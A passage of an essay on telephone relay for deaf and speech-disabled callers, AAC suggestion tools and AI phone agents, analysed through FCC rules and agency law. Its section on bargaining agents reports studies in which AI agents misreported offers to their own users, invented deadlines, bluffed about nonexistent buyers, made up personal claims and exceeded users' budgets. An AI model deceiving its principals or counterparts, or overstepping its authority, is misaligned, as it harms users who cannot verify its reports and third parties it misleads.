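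Federal rules add to the pressure on interpreters by giving companies a reason to move them quickly from one call to the next. The FCC's *Structure and Practices of the Video Relay Service Program* (2013) required providers to answer 85% of calls within 30 seconds, measured daily. A federal appeals court threw out that target in 2014, which left the older standard of 80% within two minutes, measured monthly. The 2013 order also required providers to make operators end any call that did not appear to be a legitimate VRS call under company policy, so operators with little say over how to handle a conversation had to judge whether it was genuine.

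Interviews with interpreters are good evidence of how working under the rules feels, but weaker evidence that more discretion would serve callers better, since interpreters have a professional interest in having it. Deaf callers might prefer an interpreter who asks what the call is about, or they might find the question intrusive.

### Choices that translation software cannot avoid

A better translation model makes fewer mistakes, but it still has to choose between correct versions. One such choice in Spanish is between formal and familiar address, and another is gender. If the clinic patient adds, "I want a different doctor", the software has to choose between "otra doctora", which specifies a woman, and "otro doctor", which suggests a man or leaves the gender open.

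ASL has the reverse problem, because a signer refers to an absent person by pointing to a place in the signing space, which doesn't indicate gender. English usually requires "he" or "she", and even "they" may sound like a deliberate choice. At the pediatric examination, the interpreter translated the mother's pointing signs as "he" and "him". This was easy because the boy was in the room, but software that interprets a call about "my boss" may have no way to tell the boss's gender.

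Word order can force a larger change. The pediatrician asked how many times the boy had vomited since it started. Metzger's interpreter began in English word order, then started again with the signs for "start sick, vomit, how often?", because ASL generally puts events in the order they happened. She also shifted from leaning back to leaning forward to show time passing. A system that produced one sign for each English word would have been more literal and harder to understand.

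Idioms also cause trouble between spoken languages. If a patient says "I've been under the weather", a literal Spanish translation will puzzle the receptionist, while the Spanish for "I've been ill" loses the suggestion that the illness was minor.

Live translation software also has to coordinate the conversation. It must determine how long a pause means that a speaker has finished, and what to do when both people talk at once. If it needs something repeated, the receptionist hears the same synthetic voice say "I didn't catch that" and has to guess who "I" refers to. The pediatrician had the same difficulty even though the two women were sitting in front of him.

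Automated relay within one language avoids most of this influence. The software still has to choose an intonation when it reads typed words aloud, and its captions must punctuate a spoken "Thursday" as either a question or a statement. These few choices can mislead someone, but the software keeps the user's own words.

### Interpreters as a model for AI

If every interpreter shapes the conversation, software that learns from interpreters may learn their habits too. In *Deaf in AI*, the deaf scholar Maartje De Meulder (2025) makes a version of this argument about sign language AI. Developers are short of recordings of deaf people signing in everyday life, so they often use broadcasts with a sign language interpreter. De Meulder points out that these interpreters are mostly hearing people who learned to sign later in life and who translate at the speed of someone else's speech. Their signing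 differs from the way deaf people sign among themselves.

Deaf people already adjust their signing so that interpreters will understand them. De Meulder worries that they will have to do the same for software trained on interpreters, and that people with regional or unusual signing will struggle most. She also objects to developers who treat human interpreters as the standard for AI to match or replace. She thinks the technology should support the ways deaf people themselves use signed and written languages.

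She acknowledges the drawbacks of human interpreters. Some deaf people told her they would gladly do without them, and she describes the work deaf people put into preparing an interpreter and managing the relationship. Software is available at any hour and has no personal attitudes, though it does have biases. She fears that governments will use it to save money by withdrawing interpreters from people who still want them. The paper argues from existing research and some anecdotes, and does not measure how often this happens. Its point about training data is harder to dismiss, because a system can perfectly match the interpreters it was trained on and still sign in a way that few deaf people do.

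A different approach is to accept that AI will influence a conversation and try to limit its authority. *In the Middle, Not on Top* (Gong, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes CLEAR, a system for written messages between patients and clinicians, meant for places where a clinician may see 40 to 80 patients a day for five to seven minutes each. CLEAR restates medical instructions in simpler language, helps patients draft questions at home, and gives the clinician a summary of their concerns. The clinician makes the medical decisions and answers the patient.

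Gong and colleagues first worked with 6 clinicians and 20 patients to find out what was needed, then ran a user study with 8 clinicians and 20 patients. Patients said they were less embarrassed asking the software, CLEAR, "basic" questions, and clinicians said they spent less effort preparing replies. Participants often considered CLEAR more consistent than a hurried conversation. But the researchers also found that this consistency could make uncertain medical information seem definite, and they warn that people may treat a summary as the official record even when it leaves something out.

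The studies were small and relied on participants' own reports of the benefits. They also covered written messages, which, unlike telephone calls, leave time to check a draft. But the risk is easy to see at the clinic, where a summary might turn "need move appt, not Tuesday, told you twice already" into "patient requests a new appointment", which is accurate but omits the complaint. Software with no medical authority would then have determined what the clinic learned.

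### Forced choices and optional ones

Defenders of strict relay can accept nearly all of this research and still keep a narrower form of their rule. When the languages force a choice, such as between formal and familiar Spanish, the intermediary should pick the version closest to what the user said, and it should otherwise leave the message alone. Having to make that choice does not permit it to add an apology.

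Ilona's interview contains both kinds of choice. She had to find some Swedish word for "retrain", and no word would have matched the Russian exactly. But she could have put the officer's question to Alisa instead of answering it herself. She also did not have to soften Alisa's remark that medicine in Sweden was probably less developed than in the Soviet Union, which she translated as medical development being "not at the same level". Wadensjö suggests that the change may have saved everyone some embarrassment, but it also meant that the officer did not hear exactly what Alisa thought.

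The narrower rule can prevent an interpreter from giving useful advice. For example, an interpreter who correctly suspected that a deaf patient was about to agree to an unnecessary operation could not privately advise the patient to wait. But another interpreter might be just as confident and wrong, and a surgeon who did not know about the advice could not reply to it.

Metzger's findings are compatible with the narrower rule. She concludes that interpreters can limit their influence and should choose deliberately where they have it. The additions that worked best in her recordings were mostly short and practical, such as getting the mother's attention before someone spoke to her. Rule-writers can list such additions in advance, as relay services do when they have operators report a ringing line or explain relay to a new receptionist.

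Tone is harder to put on a list. Japanese verbs have plain and polite forms, so a Japanese translation of "told you twice already" must use one or the other. The plain form could insult a receptionist far more than the English would, while the polite form could make the complaint sound milder than the patient intended. Each form is faithful to part of the original, and the patient is best placed to choose between them, if the software explains the difference before it speaks.

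## The view that help is acceptable when the user controls it

A more permissive view of the intermediary's duty gives the most weight to whether the user controls changes to the message. It lets an operator or AI system shorten, interpret or reword a message, even heavily, if the user orders the change and can stop it. A patient who picks the polite form of a Japanese verb, for example, changes how a complaint sounds, but does so by choice. Under this view, software may also soften "told you twice already" if the patient asks it to, but not on its own initiative.

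The FCC never adopted this as a general principle, but it wrote the idea into three exceptions to the verbatim rule.

### Summaries and typed ASL

The simplest exception is for summaries. Suppose the clinic plays a recording of about 600 words on how to prepare for a blood test. An operator typing at the minimum speed of 60 words a minute would need ten minutes to relay it all, but the patient can ask for the main points instead. A summary removes far more than polishing does, yet the FCC permits it because the user "specifically requests" it.

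The exception for typed ASL works in both directions. The FCC's *Report and Order and Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2000) explains that ASL has no written form, so a signer who types in ASL uses English words with a different grammar. If the user asks, the operator puts the message into standard spoken English and types the reply in the ASL style. The FCC reasoned that without this help the two sides might misunderstand each other, and the call would not be functionally equivalent to an ordinary one.

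If the user has made this request, the operator on the clinic call could say, "I need to move my appointment. Not Tuesday. I've told you twice already." This changes the grammar but keeps the complaint and the ambiguity about Tuesday. Without the request, the operator has to read the line as typed and should not guess whether the clipped grammar comes from ASL or from haste.

Both exceptions also give the user power over the other party's words. The receptionist cannot decide whether the patient receives a summary, and may never learn that the operator left something out. The user-control view does little to protect the receptionist in these cases.

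### Why the FCC added speech-to-speech relay

In speech-to-speech relay (STS), the operator may "facilitate" the call without being asked, as long as this does not interfere with the user's independence, the user keeps control of the conversation, and the user does not object.

In the 1990s, people with severe speech disabilities had few ways to use the telephone. Strangers often hung up on them, and many also had physical disabilities that made it hard to type on a TTY. The FCC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (1998) put the number of Americans with speech disabilities at about 2.5 million. It cited an estimate that up to 76% of those with severe speech disabilities were unemployed.

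Groups representing users wanted the FCC to make speech-to-speech relay (STS) a national requirement. Telephone companies and state administrators generally opposed this, and many argued that the market would supply the service. Southwestern Bell argued the law covered only services based on TTYs. In 2000 the FCC sided with the users and gave telephone companies until March 1, 2001 to offer it. Ten states were offering STS by then, although in Maryland it made up less than 1% of relay calls.

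The same order dropped the verbatim rule for STS. California, which had experience with the service, had reported that operators did better when they helped a call along than when they only repeated the caller's words. The FCC concluded that strict relay was "at odds with the best role of the CA". If a user says a word several times before managing the next one, the operator can leave out the repetitions. If a user with poor short-term memory is about to hang up on an answering machine, the operator can remind them to leave a number.

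The statutory ban on intentional alteration was still an obstacle. The FCC dealt with this by describing it as a ban on altering "the meaning of the conversation", although the word "meaning" is not in the statute. An operator who drops a repeated word has literally altered the conversation, so STS help depends on this looser reading. A company that wanted to offer AI rewording could try the same argument, but it would have to show that the rewording preserved the meaning.

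### How much help is too much

In discussing operator help, the FCC cites only supporters. The disputes over STS were about its cost, the demand for it and how soon it should start. One supporter's proposals better illustrate the harder question of where help should stop.

In *Comments on the STS Notice of Proposed Rule Making*, the speech pathologist Sarah Blackstone (1998) wrote that helping communication "takes priority over transparency". In her view, an operator could correct a telephone number that the user had just received and was repeating wrongly, but should never give advice or opinions, or help in a way that could interfere with the user's independence. Blackstone admitted that this might look self-contradictory, but argued that STS users vary widely in intellectual capacity, so a reminder that one user needs could intrude on another.

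Blackstone was strictest about guesswork. "Articulate" can sound like "article", and "pants" like "Lance". An operator who was unsure of a word had to ask the user before saying anything to the other party. Blackstone also wanted all three people to hear one another throughout the call, so the user would know what the operator had said.

She thought the needs of deaf TTY users were different enough to be a threat. Deaf people had more political influence, so she asked the FCC to keep every STS center at least ten miles from any TTY relay center to prevent deaf users' preferences from dominating. The FCC's 2000 order instead encouraged states to share regional or national centers.

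Blackstone warned that many potential users could not respond to the FCC's proposal because of their disabilities. Her filing lists Bob Segalman as its contact, and he also filed his own comments and later spent six months advising the FCC part-time on STS. The record is therefore much better evidence of what experienced advocates wanted than of whether users ever found operators' help overbearing.

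STS use has stayed small but steady, at under 400,000 minutes a year, while use of other telephone-line relay has collapsed. The FCC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) proposed paying for an internet version from the national relay fund. Operators could watch users over video and use their facial expressions and gestures to work out what they meant. A nonprofit had requested this in 2011. The FCC also asked whether internet STS should let users choose speech recognition software trained on unusual speech.

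Such software would make Blackstone's ban on guesswork hard to apply, because all speech recognition is a kind of guesswork. A workable version of the ban would require the software to stop and check with the user whenever two readings were almost equally likely. This would slow the call, but without it a fluent synthetic voice could say "article" with no sign of doubt when the user said "articulate".

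### The three STS conditions as tests for AI

The FCC's rule does not define independence, control or objection, so applying it to AI rewording takes some interpretation. One reasonable version is this:

| STS condition | What it means on a relay call | Test for AI rewording |
|---|---|---|
| No interference with the user's independence | The operator may remind the user to leave a number but does not decide what the message is. | Does the software leave the user every decision that the user can make? |
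| The user keeps control | The user decides what to say and can turn down help. | Do the user's own words go out unless the user picks others, and is keeping them just as easy? |
| The user does not object | The user hears the operator's version and can correct it. | Can the user see or hear the new wording, and understand it, in time to stop it? |

An app might come with a "polish" setting switched on by default. When the patient types the usual line, the receptionist hears the polite version, with "my Tuesday appointment" and "I may have mentioned this". The software has decided how to handle the complaint and which day the appointment is on, so it fails the independence test. It also fails the control test, because the patient did not choose these words.

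Leaving polishing switched on does not show that a deaf patient consented to it, though the company might argue that it does. Silence is reasonable evidence of consent in STS because the user can normally hear the operator and object, but a deaf patient cannot hear the polished sentence. Ticking a box at sign-up does not solve this, since the patient agreed to polishing in general without seeing what it would do to this sentence. The exceptions for summaries and typed ASL also depend on a specific request.

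A one-tap suggestion does much better. The app shows the typed line beside an alternative, such as "Can I move my appointment? Not Tuesday. I've told you twice already," and sends nothing until the patient taps one. The FCC rule for relay provides a small precedent for this kind of offer. An STS operator who notices that a user is about to give several people the same information may offer to repeat it for the user.

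If sending the app's suggestion takes one tap and sending the original takes three, the design pushes the patient toward the app's wording. The patient also has to be able to judge how the suggestion changes the message. Someone whose appointment is on Monday will probably notice if the suggestion says "my Tuesday appointment", but a patient who thinks in ASL may not notice that "I may have mentioned this" withdraws an accusation. The app could display a short, plain note such as "This version no longer says that you told them twice."

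A patient can give the app a standing instruction, such as "Put my typing into ordinary English, but keep my complaints as strong as I make them," instead of choosing at every turn. Such an instruction is close to a request for ASL interpretation. It passes the tests fairly well as long as the app shows the patient the result before speaking and lets the patient suspend the instruction during a call.

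"Make me sound nice" is a much worse instruction, because it lets the software decide whether to keep the complaint at all. An instruction can also stay in effect after the user stops wanting it. A patient who wants to sound gentle with a nervous new receptionist may not want the same tone six months later with a landlord who won't fix the heating. And if the instruction is as broad as "get me an appointment", the call becomes a delegated one.

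Relay rules don't currently allow any of this outside STS. Supporters of user control would have to persuade the FCC that a request for better wording deserves the same respect as a request for a summary.

### Speech-generating devices

People who speak through devices already use AI suggestions in conversation. Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers ways of adding to or replacing speech, from picture boards to devices that read typed text aloud. Some users type on a keyboard, while others select letters with their eyes or a single switch.

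These methods are slow. Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, put ordinary speech at over 150 words a minute and some text-based AAC at about 2. At 2 words a minute, the clinic patient's nine-word message takes four and a half minutes, and a receptionist may well hang up before it is finished.

Devices have long predicted the next letter or word, but a language model can propose a whole sentence, using the conversation so far and the user's past messages. Accepting one could save minutes for someone who needs several switch presses per letter, though a wrong suggestion takes effort to read and reject. Frisch and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure more than speed. They suggest having users review their own logs and rate both the accuracy of the AI's wording and how much say they had in it. Their paper sets out problems and methods and does not test a device.

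The closest look at daily use comes from *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025), a study whose only participant was its lead author, Tobias Weinberg. Weinberg has used AAC full-time for more than a decade. He recorded what he typed in conversation for seven months, trained a language model on a filtered version, and then used its suggestions every day for three months while keeping a diary.

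Weinberg had about as much control as a user could have. He chose the training data, helped design the app and could turn down any suggestion, but the system still changed what he said. During the seven months of recording, before the model had suggested anything, he avoided swear words and certain jokes because he knew the app was saving them. He then removed expressions that he did not want the model to produce on its own. The resulting model was "well-behaved" and had learned little of his slang or dark humor.

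In daily conversation, the model imitated his multicultural way of speaking, but it sounded politer than he did and sometimes suggested intimate details at the wrong moment.

The study cannot show how common these effects are, because Weinberg types on a full keyboard, has no cognitive impairment and was studying his own invention. The researchers recorded which suggestions he accepted and rejected but did not measure the effort of reading them. Checking a suggestion may use up some of the time it saves in typing, and the study does not show whether he saved time overall.

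*Why So Serious?*, an earlier study that Weinberg and colleagues cite, looked at humor, where a late reply is often useless. It found that some AAC users gave up part of their authorship when they were short of time, while others worried about authenticity. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026), a paper on cultural identity in AI-generated AAC voices, draws a broader definition of agency from such research, in which a speaker needs to join in on time, remain the author of what they say and still be recognizable as themselves.

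Equating control with choosing every word leaves out timing. A user may compose a perfect joke but deliver it after the conversation has moved on. For some people, accepting a close-enough sentence is a sensible use of control.

Even when a user chooses carefully, the listener may not realize it. Frisch and colleagues warn that conversation partners may wrongly conclude that the AI is deciding what to say. The clinic receptionist might dismiss "I've told you twice already" as something the software made up.

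### Tired users and persuasive suggestions

A user's approval of a suggestion is weak evidence that they wanted to say it if rejecting it takes much more effort. Weinberg and colleagues point out that for people who type slowly or with difficulty, accepting a sentence may be quick while editing or rejecting it is disproportionately hard. Frisch and colleagues expect users to accept longer predictions as they tire, and suggest that a device could offer more of them then. This would probably save effort, as they intend, but the software would also write more of the conversation when the user is least able to edit or reject its suggestions.

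Suppose the clinic patient uses a single switch and has already made two calls that morning. The receptionist answers, and the device offers three replies: "I'd like to make an appointment", "I need to reschedule" and "I have a question about my bill". The patient picks "I need to reschedule" because typing a message would take four and a half minutes. The complaint is lost, but nobody altered the patient's message, since the patient never typed one. Even a strict operator could read out the selected sentence without breaking the verbatim rule.

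Suggestions may also change what people want to say. Weinberg and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which AI writing assistants that favored a particular opinion influenced both what people wrote and what they believed afterward. The experiments tested writing, where people usually have time to reconsider, and not live calls. But they cast doubt on the assumption that a user starts with a settled message and only checks whether the software has matched it.

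People's sense of authorship is not a dependable safeguard either. Weinberg and colleagues describe research by Draxler and colleagues on the "AI Ghostwriter Effect", in which people often did not feel that AI-generated text was theirs but still presented themselves as its author. Personalizing the text did not fix this. Their sense of ownership grew mainly when they had more influence over the content.

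That result favors designs in which the user writes first. If the patient types even "move appt, told twice" before the software offers a full sentence, the patient can compare the suggestion with those words, and the complaint may stay in the message. Ready-made replies are still useful for someone who cannot type four words in time. They should include an easy way to add "and I'm annoyed", and the device should not offer fewer blunt options as the user gets tired.

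Supporters of strict relay could take these findings as a reason to ban suggestions. A ban would make little difference to the deaf patient who types quickly, but it could prevent the patient who uses a single switch from making the call. Blackstone's point about STS users also applies here: the same help can be an intrusion on one person and a necessity for another, and the user can usually judge which it is better than the company can.

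STS operators face a similar problem when they ask questions, which can clear up a misunderstanding but can also pressure a caller to explain more than they wanted to. When the FCC considered letting video relay interpreters question callers, it asked how to protect the independence of a caller who chose not to answer. An AI system that asks "Would you like to sound friendlier?" before every sentence raises the same concern, because many people would give in after refusing several times.

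### Calls with nobody in between

Users have the most control over their wording when there is no intermediary. In direct video calling, a deaf customer signs to a company employee who also uses ASL, so no interpreter has to decide whether a signed complaint should sound brisk or rude in English. Some customer call centers offer this. In 2025 the FCC asked how widely businesses and government agencies had adopted it and whether the FCC should do more to encourage its use. The notice cites a letter from TDIforAccess, Deaf Equality, and Communication Service for the Deaf in support of exploring the option.

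Direct text can work for people who do not share a sign language. Real-time text sends each character as the user types it, in the same call as speech. In 2024 TDIforAccess, Gallaudet University and members of the association of state relay administrators told the FCC that this technology was "desperately needed" on landlines. The FCC has since asked whether calls with real-time text at both ends need an operator.

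With real-time text, the receptionist would read "need move appt, not Tuesday, told you twice already" exactly as the patient wrote it, without a stranger's voice adding a tone. The message might still seem rude, but the receptionist would see that it was typed in a hurry and could type back "which day is your appt now?"

Neither option is available everywhere. Direct video calling needs a signer at the clinic, and landline phones do not yet have real-time text built in. Both options usually require broadband or a suitable mobile device. To cut costs, a clinic could also use texting as an excuse to stop taking relay calls, which would not help a patient who signs fluently but finds written English hard.

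Weinberg often avoids the synthetic voice too. He types in large letters on his phone and turns the screen toward the other person, so they can read his words while watching his face. His expression conveys the tone, which the device would otherwise set.

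## The view that an AI caller is a representative, not a relay

Relay rules depend on the user typing, signing or speaking something for the intermediary to convey. On a delegated call, the user supplies only a goal, so a duty to repeat the user's words cannot apply. Several scholars who write about AI therefore start from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, such as real estate agents and assistants who book their managers' flights.

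### Principals, agents and third parties

In agency law, an agent acts for a principal in dealings with a third party. On the clinic call, the patient would be the principal, the AI caller the agent, and the clinic the third party. US courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which an agent agrees to act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control".

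The definition requires the agent to be a person, so software does not literally qualify. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), law professor Deven Desai and computer scientist Mark Riedl argue against applying agency law directly to AI. They treat it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Engineers can meet some of those goals in ways no employer could, for example by limiting which functions of another company's system the software can reach.

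Agency law also determines when an agent's words bind the principal. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act done. Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the agent has authority.

Suppose the patient tells the software to accept only the usual doctor, but it accepts a different one and agrees to a $50 charge for late cancellation. The software had no actual authority to do this, so whether the patient owes the charge depends on what the clinic had reason to believe. The software's claim to speak for the patient is not enough, because an agent cannot create its own authority. The clinic would have a better case if the patient had told the clinic that an assistant would handle bookings. Switching off the software's permission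 to book might not protect the patient, because apparent authority lasts as long as the clinic can reasonably believe the software has permission.

The patient bears this risk because, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains, the principal is responsible for managing how much authority the agent appears to have, so the third party does not have to check whether the agent is behaving properly. Dalley argues more broadly in *A Theory of Agency Law* that people who choose to act through others should not escape the consequences of that choice.

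In *Germano*, the court could treat relayed words as the employer's own because the operator was only a conduit. Agency law reaches a similar result even when the speaker is not a conduit, so the patient can be responsible for a promise without having chosen or even seen its wording.

### Where an agent's duties part from an operator's

The Restatement's duties have rough counterparts in the relay rules, but they often require different conduct.

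| Duty of an agent | Relay counterpart | On the clinic call |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty: act for the principal's benefit (§ 8.01) | Relay both sides' words, whomever they help | An agent can drop "told you twice already" if it might annoy the receptionist. An operator has to say it. |
| Obedience: follow lawful instructions (§ 8.09) | Say what the user says | An agent has to work out what "not Tuesday" is for. An operator says "not Tuesday". |
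| Authority: act only within it (§ 8.09) | Leave decisions to the user | An agent can accept Thursday if the patient left the day open. An operator can't accept anything. |
| Disclosure: give the principal the facts that matter (§ 8.11) | Relay everything the other party says | An agent can leave out the small talk. An operator types it. |
| Confidentiality: never use the principal's secrets for anyone else's purposes (§ 8.05) | Tell nobody and keep no record after the call | An agent can remember the patient's date of birth for next time. An operator cannot. |

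The two roles conflict most over judgment. An agent must interpret instructions "in a reasonable manner" to further the principal's purposes, according to a Restatement comment quoted in the online course provider Sophia's lesson on agents' duties. Suppose a patient has said "not Tuesday," the software knows the patient works until five on Tuesdays, and the clinic's only opening this month is on a Tuesday at six. An agent that refused the slot because of the instruction would serve the patient badly; it should at least ask the patient. A relay operator would type out the offer and let the patient answer.

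Relay operators can work without discretion because the user is on the line to decide how to respond. When an AI calls for a patient who is no longer on the line, the AI has to decide what to say if the receptionist offers something unexpected. If a strict rule barred it from deciding, the conversation would end there.

The two sets of rules partly agree. Hi-Line's operators had to type a remark even when the hearing caller began with "don't type this", and an agent would generally have to pass on anything they learned that the patient would want to know. But the receptionist is worse off with an agent, because an operator must relay both sides' words equally faithfully, while an agent owes loyalty only to the patient. Under the Restatement, an agent who wants to act for both sides must tell both of them so and deal fairly with each.

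### Calling systems in use

In 2018, Google introduced Duplex, a system that telephoned businesses in a natural-sounding voice to handle narrow tasks such as booking a restaurant table. Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* describes how the technology then worked behind the scenes in other products before reaching Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Owners of Google's Pixel 11 phone could test Gemini's calls by September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026).

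That November, Google vice president Josh Woodward announced a much wider release of Gemini's task feature, making it free in six countries (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). Previously, only paying subscribers could use it (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*). The calls are available in all but five US states (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*).

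Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) describes how Woodward asked Gemini to call the two nearest car dealerships and book an early service appointment for Friday. Gemini called both at once, waited on hold, booked a time and put it in the calendar, all in under five minutes. It told the dealership that it was an AI. Businesses can opt out of such calls.

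A relay operator could not have done this, because an operator handles one conversation at a time and the user has to wait on hold too. The software saved the user time, but it also had to use discretion, since it had two dealerships on the line and had to settle on one appointment.

Other services do smaller errands. *Yelp's new AI assistant will call restaurants for you* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes an assistant that calls a restaurant and texts the user how long the wait is. Several companies sell add-ons that let users ask a general AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to have a call made. They differ in what they show the user.

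| Service | Before the call | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| CALL-E | The user approves the exact plan. | A report with proof of what the two sides agreed |
| Hai Call (in testing) | The user approves a plan. | A full report |
| Call4me | The user writes a brief and chooses how far to be involved. | A transcript and a recording |
| KallyAI | The user types a request and confirms the details. | A text result, a written summary and an optional transcript |

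The details come from the companies or from short product notices: a press release on LiveNews.co.nz, *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (2026); Foroudian's *Hai AI phone call assistant* (2026) and *Call4me automates outbound phone calls*; and KallyAI's website. These sources are good evidence of what the companies offer, but not of how well it works.

When the user approves a plan, the software gets something close to actual authority and doesn't have to keep asking questions. *Trustworthy agents* makes the same case for Anthropic's coding tool, which shows the user a whole plan because people tend to tune out repeated requests for approval. A plan for a phone call is less reliable than a plan for writing code, because the other person on the call hasn't seen it. The patient can approve "any day but Tuesday", for example, and the receptionist can then ask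 whether the symptoms have changed, which the plan doesn't cover.

An AI caller can mistake an unfinished sentence for a yes. Teng Ren, who runs the company behind CALL-E, describes a restaurant host who says "Tuesday at… let me check" and a clumsy AI that cuts in with "Great, Tuesday it is" before the host has offered a time. On a relay call, the user would read the host's unfinished sentence, but on a delegated call, the user might learn only that the booking is for Tuesday.

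KallyAI markets its service to deaf people and contrasts it with relay. The company argues that VRS and TTYs make voice calls more accessible, while its software removes the user from the voice call entirely. A deaf user types "Schedule a dental cleaning for next week" and later reads that the appointment is on Tuesday at two. No interpreter listens in, but every call produces a written summary, whereas a relay operator is not allowed to keep any record.

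The company still recommends VRS for complex medical discussions, legal consultations, negotiations and any call that needs decisions in real time. Who chooses the words matters most on those calls. The clinic call could become one of them if the receptionist starts asking about symptoms instead of simply offering a new date.

Google once explored a design much closer to relay. *Easier phone calls without voice or hearing* describes Live Relay, a research project in which the phone read aloud what the user typed during the call and transcribed the other person's speech, with the processing done on the phone. It suggested replies to speed up the typing, but the user stayed in the conversation.

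### What happens when AI agents bargain

Representatives are useful partly because they may get better terms than the people they represent could. Researchers have begun to measure whether AI agents get better terms too, mostly in written bargaining.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market that the company set up for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded on their behalf, each with $100 to spend, and nobody could step in. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, and the employees handed over the actual goods.

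Anthropic also ran the market three more times without exchanging the goods. In two of the four runs, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price in the market was about $20. One broken folding bike sold for $38 with Haiku as the seller's agent and $65 with Opus, to the same buyer.

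The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, and they rated their deals just as fair as everyone else rated theirs. Of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading odds and ends, so the dollar amounts mean little elsewhere, but because the agents were randomly assigned, it's unlikely that differences between the people explain the gap.

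The agents also knew very little about their principals. One bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another told a colleague's agent that it had just been busy "moving into my new place", which it had made up.

Anthropic followed up with *Project Swap* (2026), a book exchange across six offices. Each participant chatted with Claude for about five minutes and separately ranked ten books. The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs of books. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, though random guessing would get 50%. It attributed the market's shortcomings mainly to what the agents didn't know about the people they represented. When it reran the trading with different models and instructions, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

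An earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), also found that stronger models generally got better prices. It had nine models haggle as buyers and sellers over real products, including cars and electronics. Within one family of models, the larger ones also got better prices. The seller's choice of model mattered more than the buyer's. With a weak buyer, changing the seller's model shifted the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, while changing the buyer's model against a weak seller shifted it by 2.6.

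Those models are now well out of date, but two of their failures bear directly on an agent's duties. Some buyers breached their authority by exceeding the user's budget. Buyers with generous budgets also gave in sooner, despite instructions to get the lowest price. Knowing how much the user could afford made them worse bargainers, which can't happen to an operator who knows nothing about the user's finances.

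AI agents negotiate better deals when their users stay involved, according to *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven bargaining games. In some runs, an agent worked from a written description of what its user wanted. In others, it could consult a user, played by another AI model, and needed the user's consent to the final deal. Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. An opening consultation alone produced about half that gain, and a user who only sent phrases like "I'll leave it to you" produced none.

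But agents with a user also misled people more. In 14.3% of games they misbehaved toward their own user, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48, or by inventing a deadline. Misconduct toward the other side, such as misstating an earlier offer or threatening to go to buyers who did not exist, roughly doubled. Neither kind of misconduct was associated with better deals.

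The simulated users could see what their agents told them but not what the agents said to each other. A deaf patient who delegates a call to an AI is in much the same position. The patient may get a good appointment but a false account of how the AI got it, and a measure of outcomes would include only the appointment.

Real people seem to value control even when they do worse with it. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three-person bargaining games with an AI that recommended moves, gave feedback on request or acted for them. In its review of the field, *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reports that they preferred the AI that recommended moves, although they did better with the one that acted for them. The same review warns that AI models bargaining with people have been easy to exploit through persistence and tend to concede where a person would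 hold out, which is a concern for calls to human receptionists.

The gap between strong and weak models complicates the case for replacing relay with AI calling. Relay users do not get a better appointment by paying for a better operator, because the operator does not bargain. If two deaf patients want the last slot on Thursday and both send AI callers, the patient with the more expensive model might get it, and the other might never suspect why.

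Loyal agents can also make a group worse off. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) describes four simulated settings in which several users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them.

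### The person the AI does not serve

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic calls those whose instructions Claude should follow its "principals". They are Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Claude should treat a request from anyone else, such as the receptionist, as information. It should still consider other people's interests and not deceive or harm them on a principal's behalf. If Claude called the clinic, it could keep quiet about the patient's willingness to wait until June, but it could not invent an emergency to get an earlier slot.

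OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, also ranks instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of developers, then those of users, and text from a tool or web page has no authority by itself. In the 2025 versions, the honesty rule is mainly about not misleading the people the model works for. General limits on causing harm do more to protect outsiders. Under both companies' rules, as in agency law, the receptionist can make requests of the AI but can't give it orders.

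Relay rules protect the receptionist more simply, by giving the operator no opportunity to mislead. A published rule against deceiving third parties leaves the AI that opportunity and relies on training to keep the AI from taking it. Pan and colleagues tested models from both companies, and their results suggest that training does not yet do this reliably.

### Who pays the intermediary

Relay had a serious conflict of interest that did not involve altering messages. The national relay fund pays for video relay by the minute, so companies could earn money from calls that no user needed. The FCC recounts that schemes to generate illegitimate minutes led to criminal prosecutions and that it tightened its rules between 2011 and 2013. It stopped video interpreters from working at home and barred companies from contracting out interpreting to firms it had not certified, though it has since relaxed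 both restrictions. It also prohibits video relay companies from offering people incentives to sign up or make calls.

An operator could follow the verbatim rule perfectly on a sham call. The rule protects the message, but following it doesn't establish that the call serves anyone, so the FCC had to regulate payment for relay calls separately.

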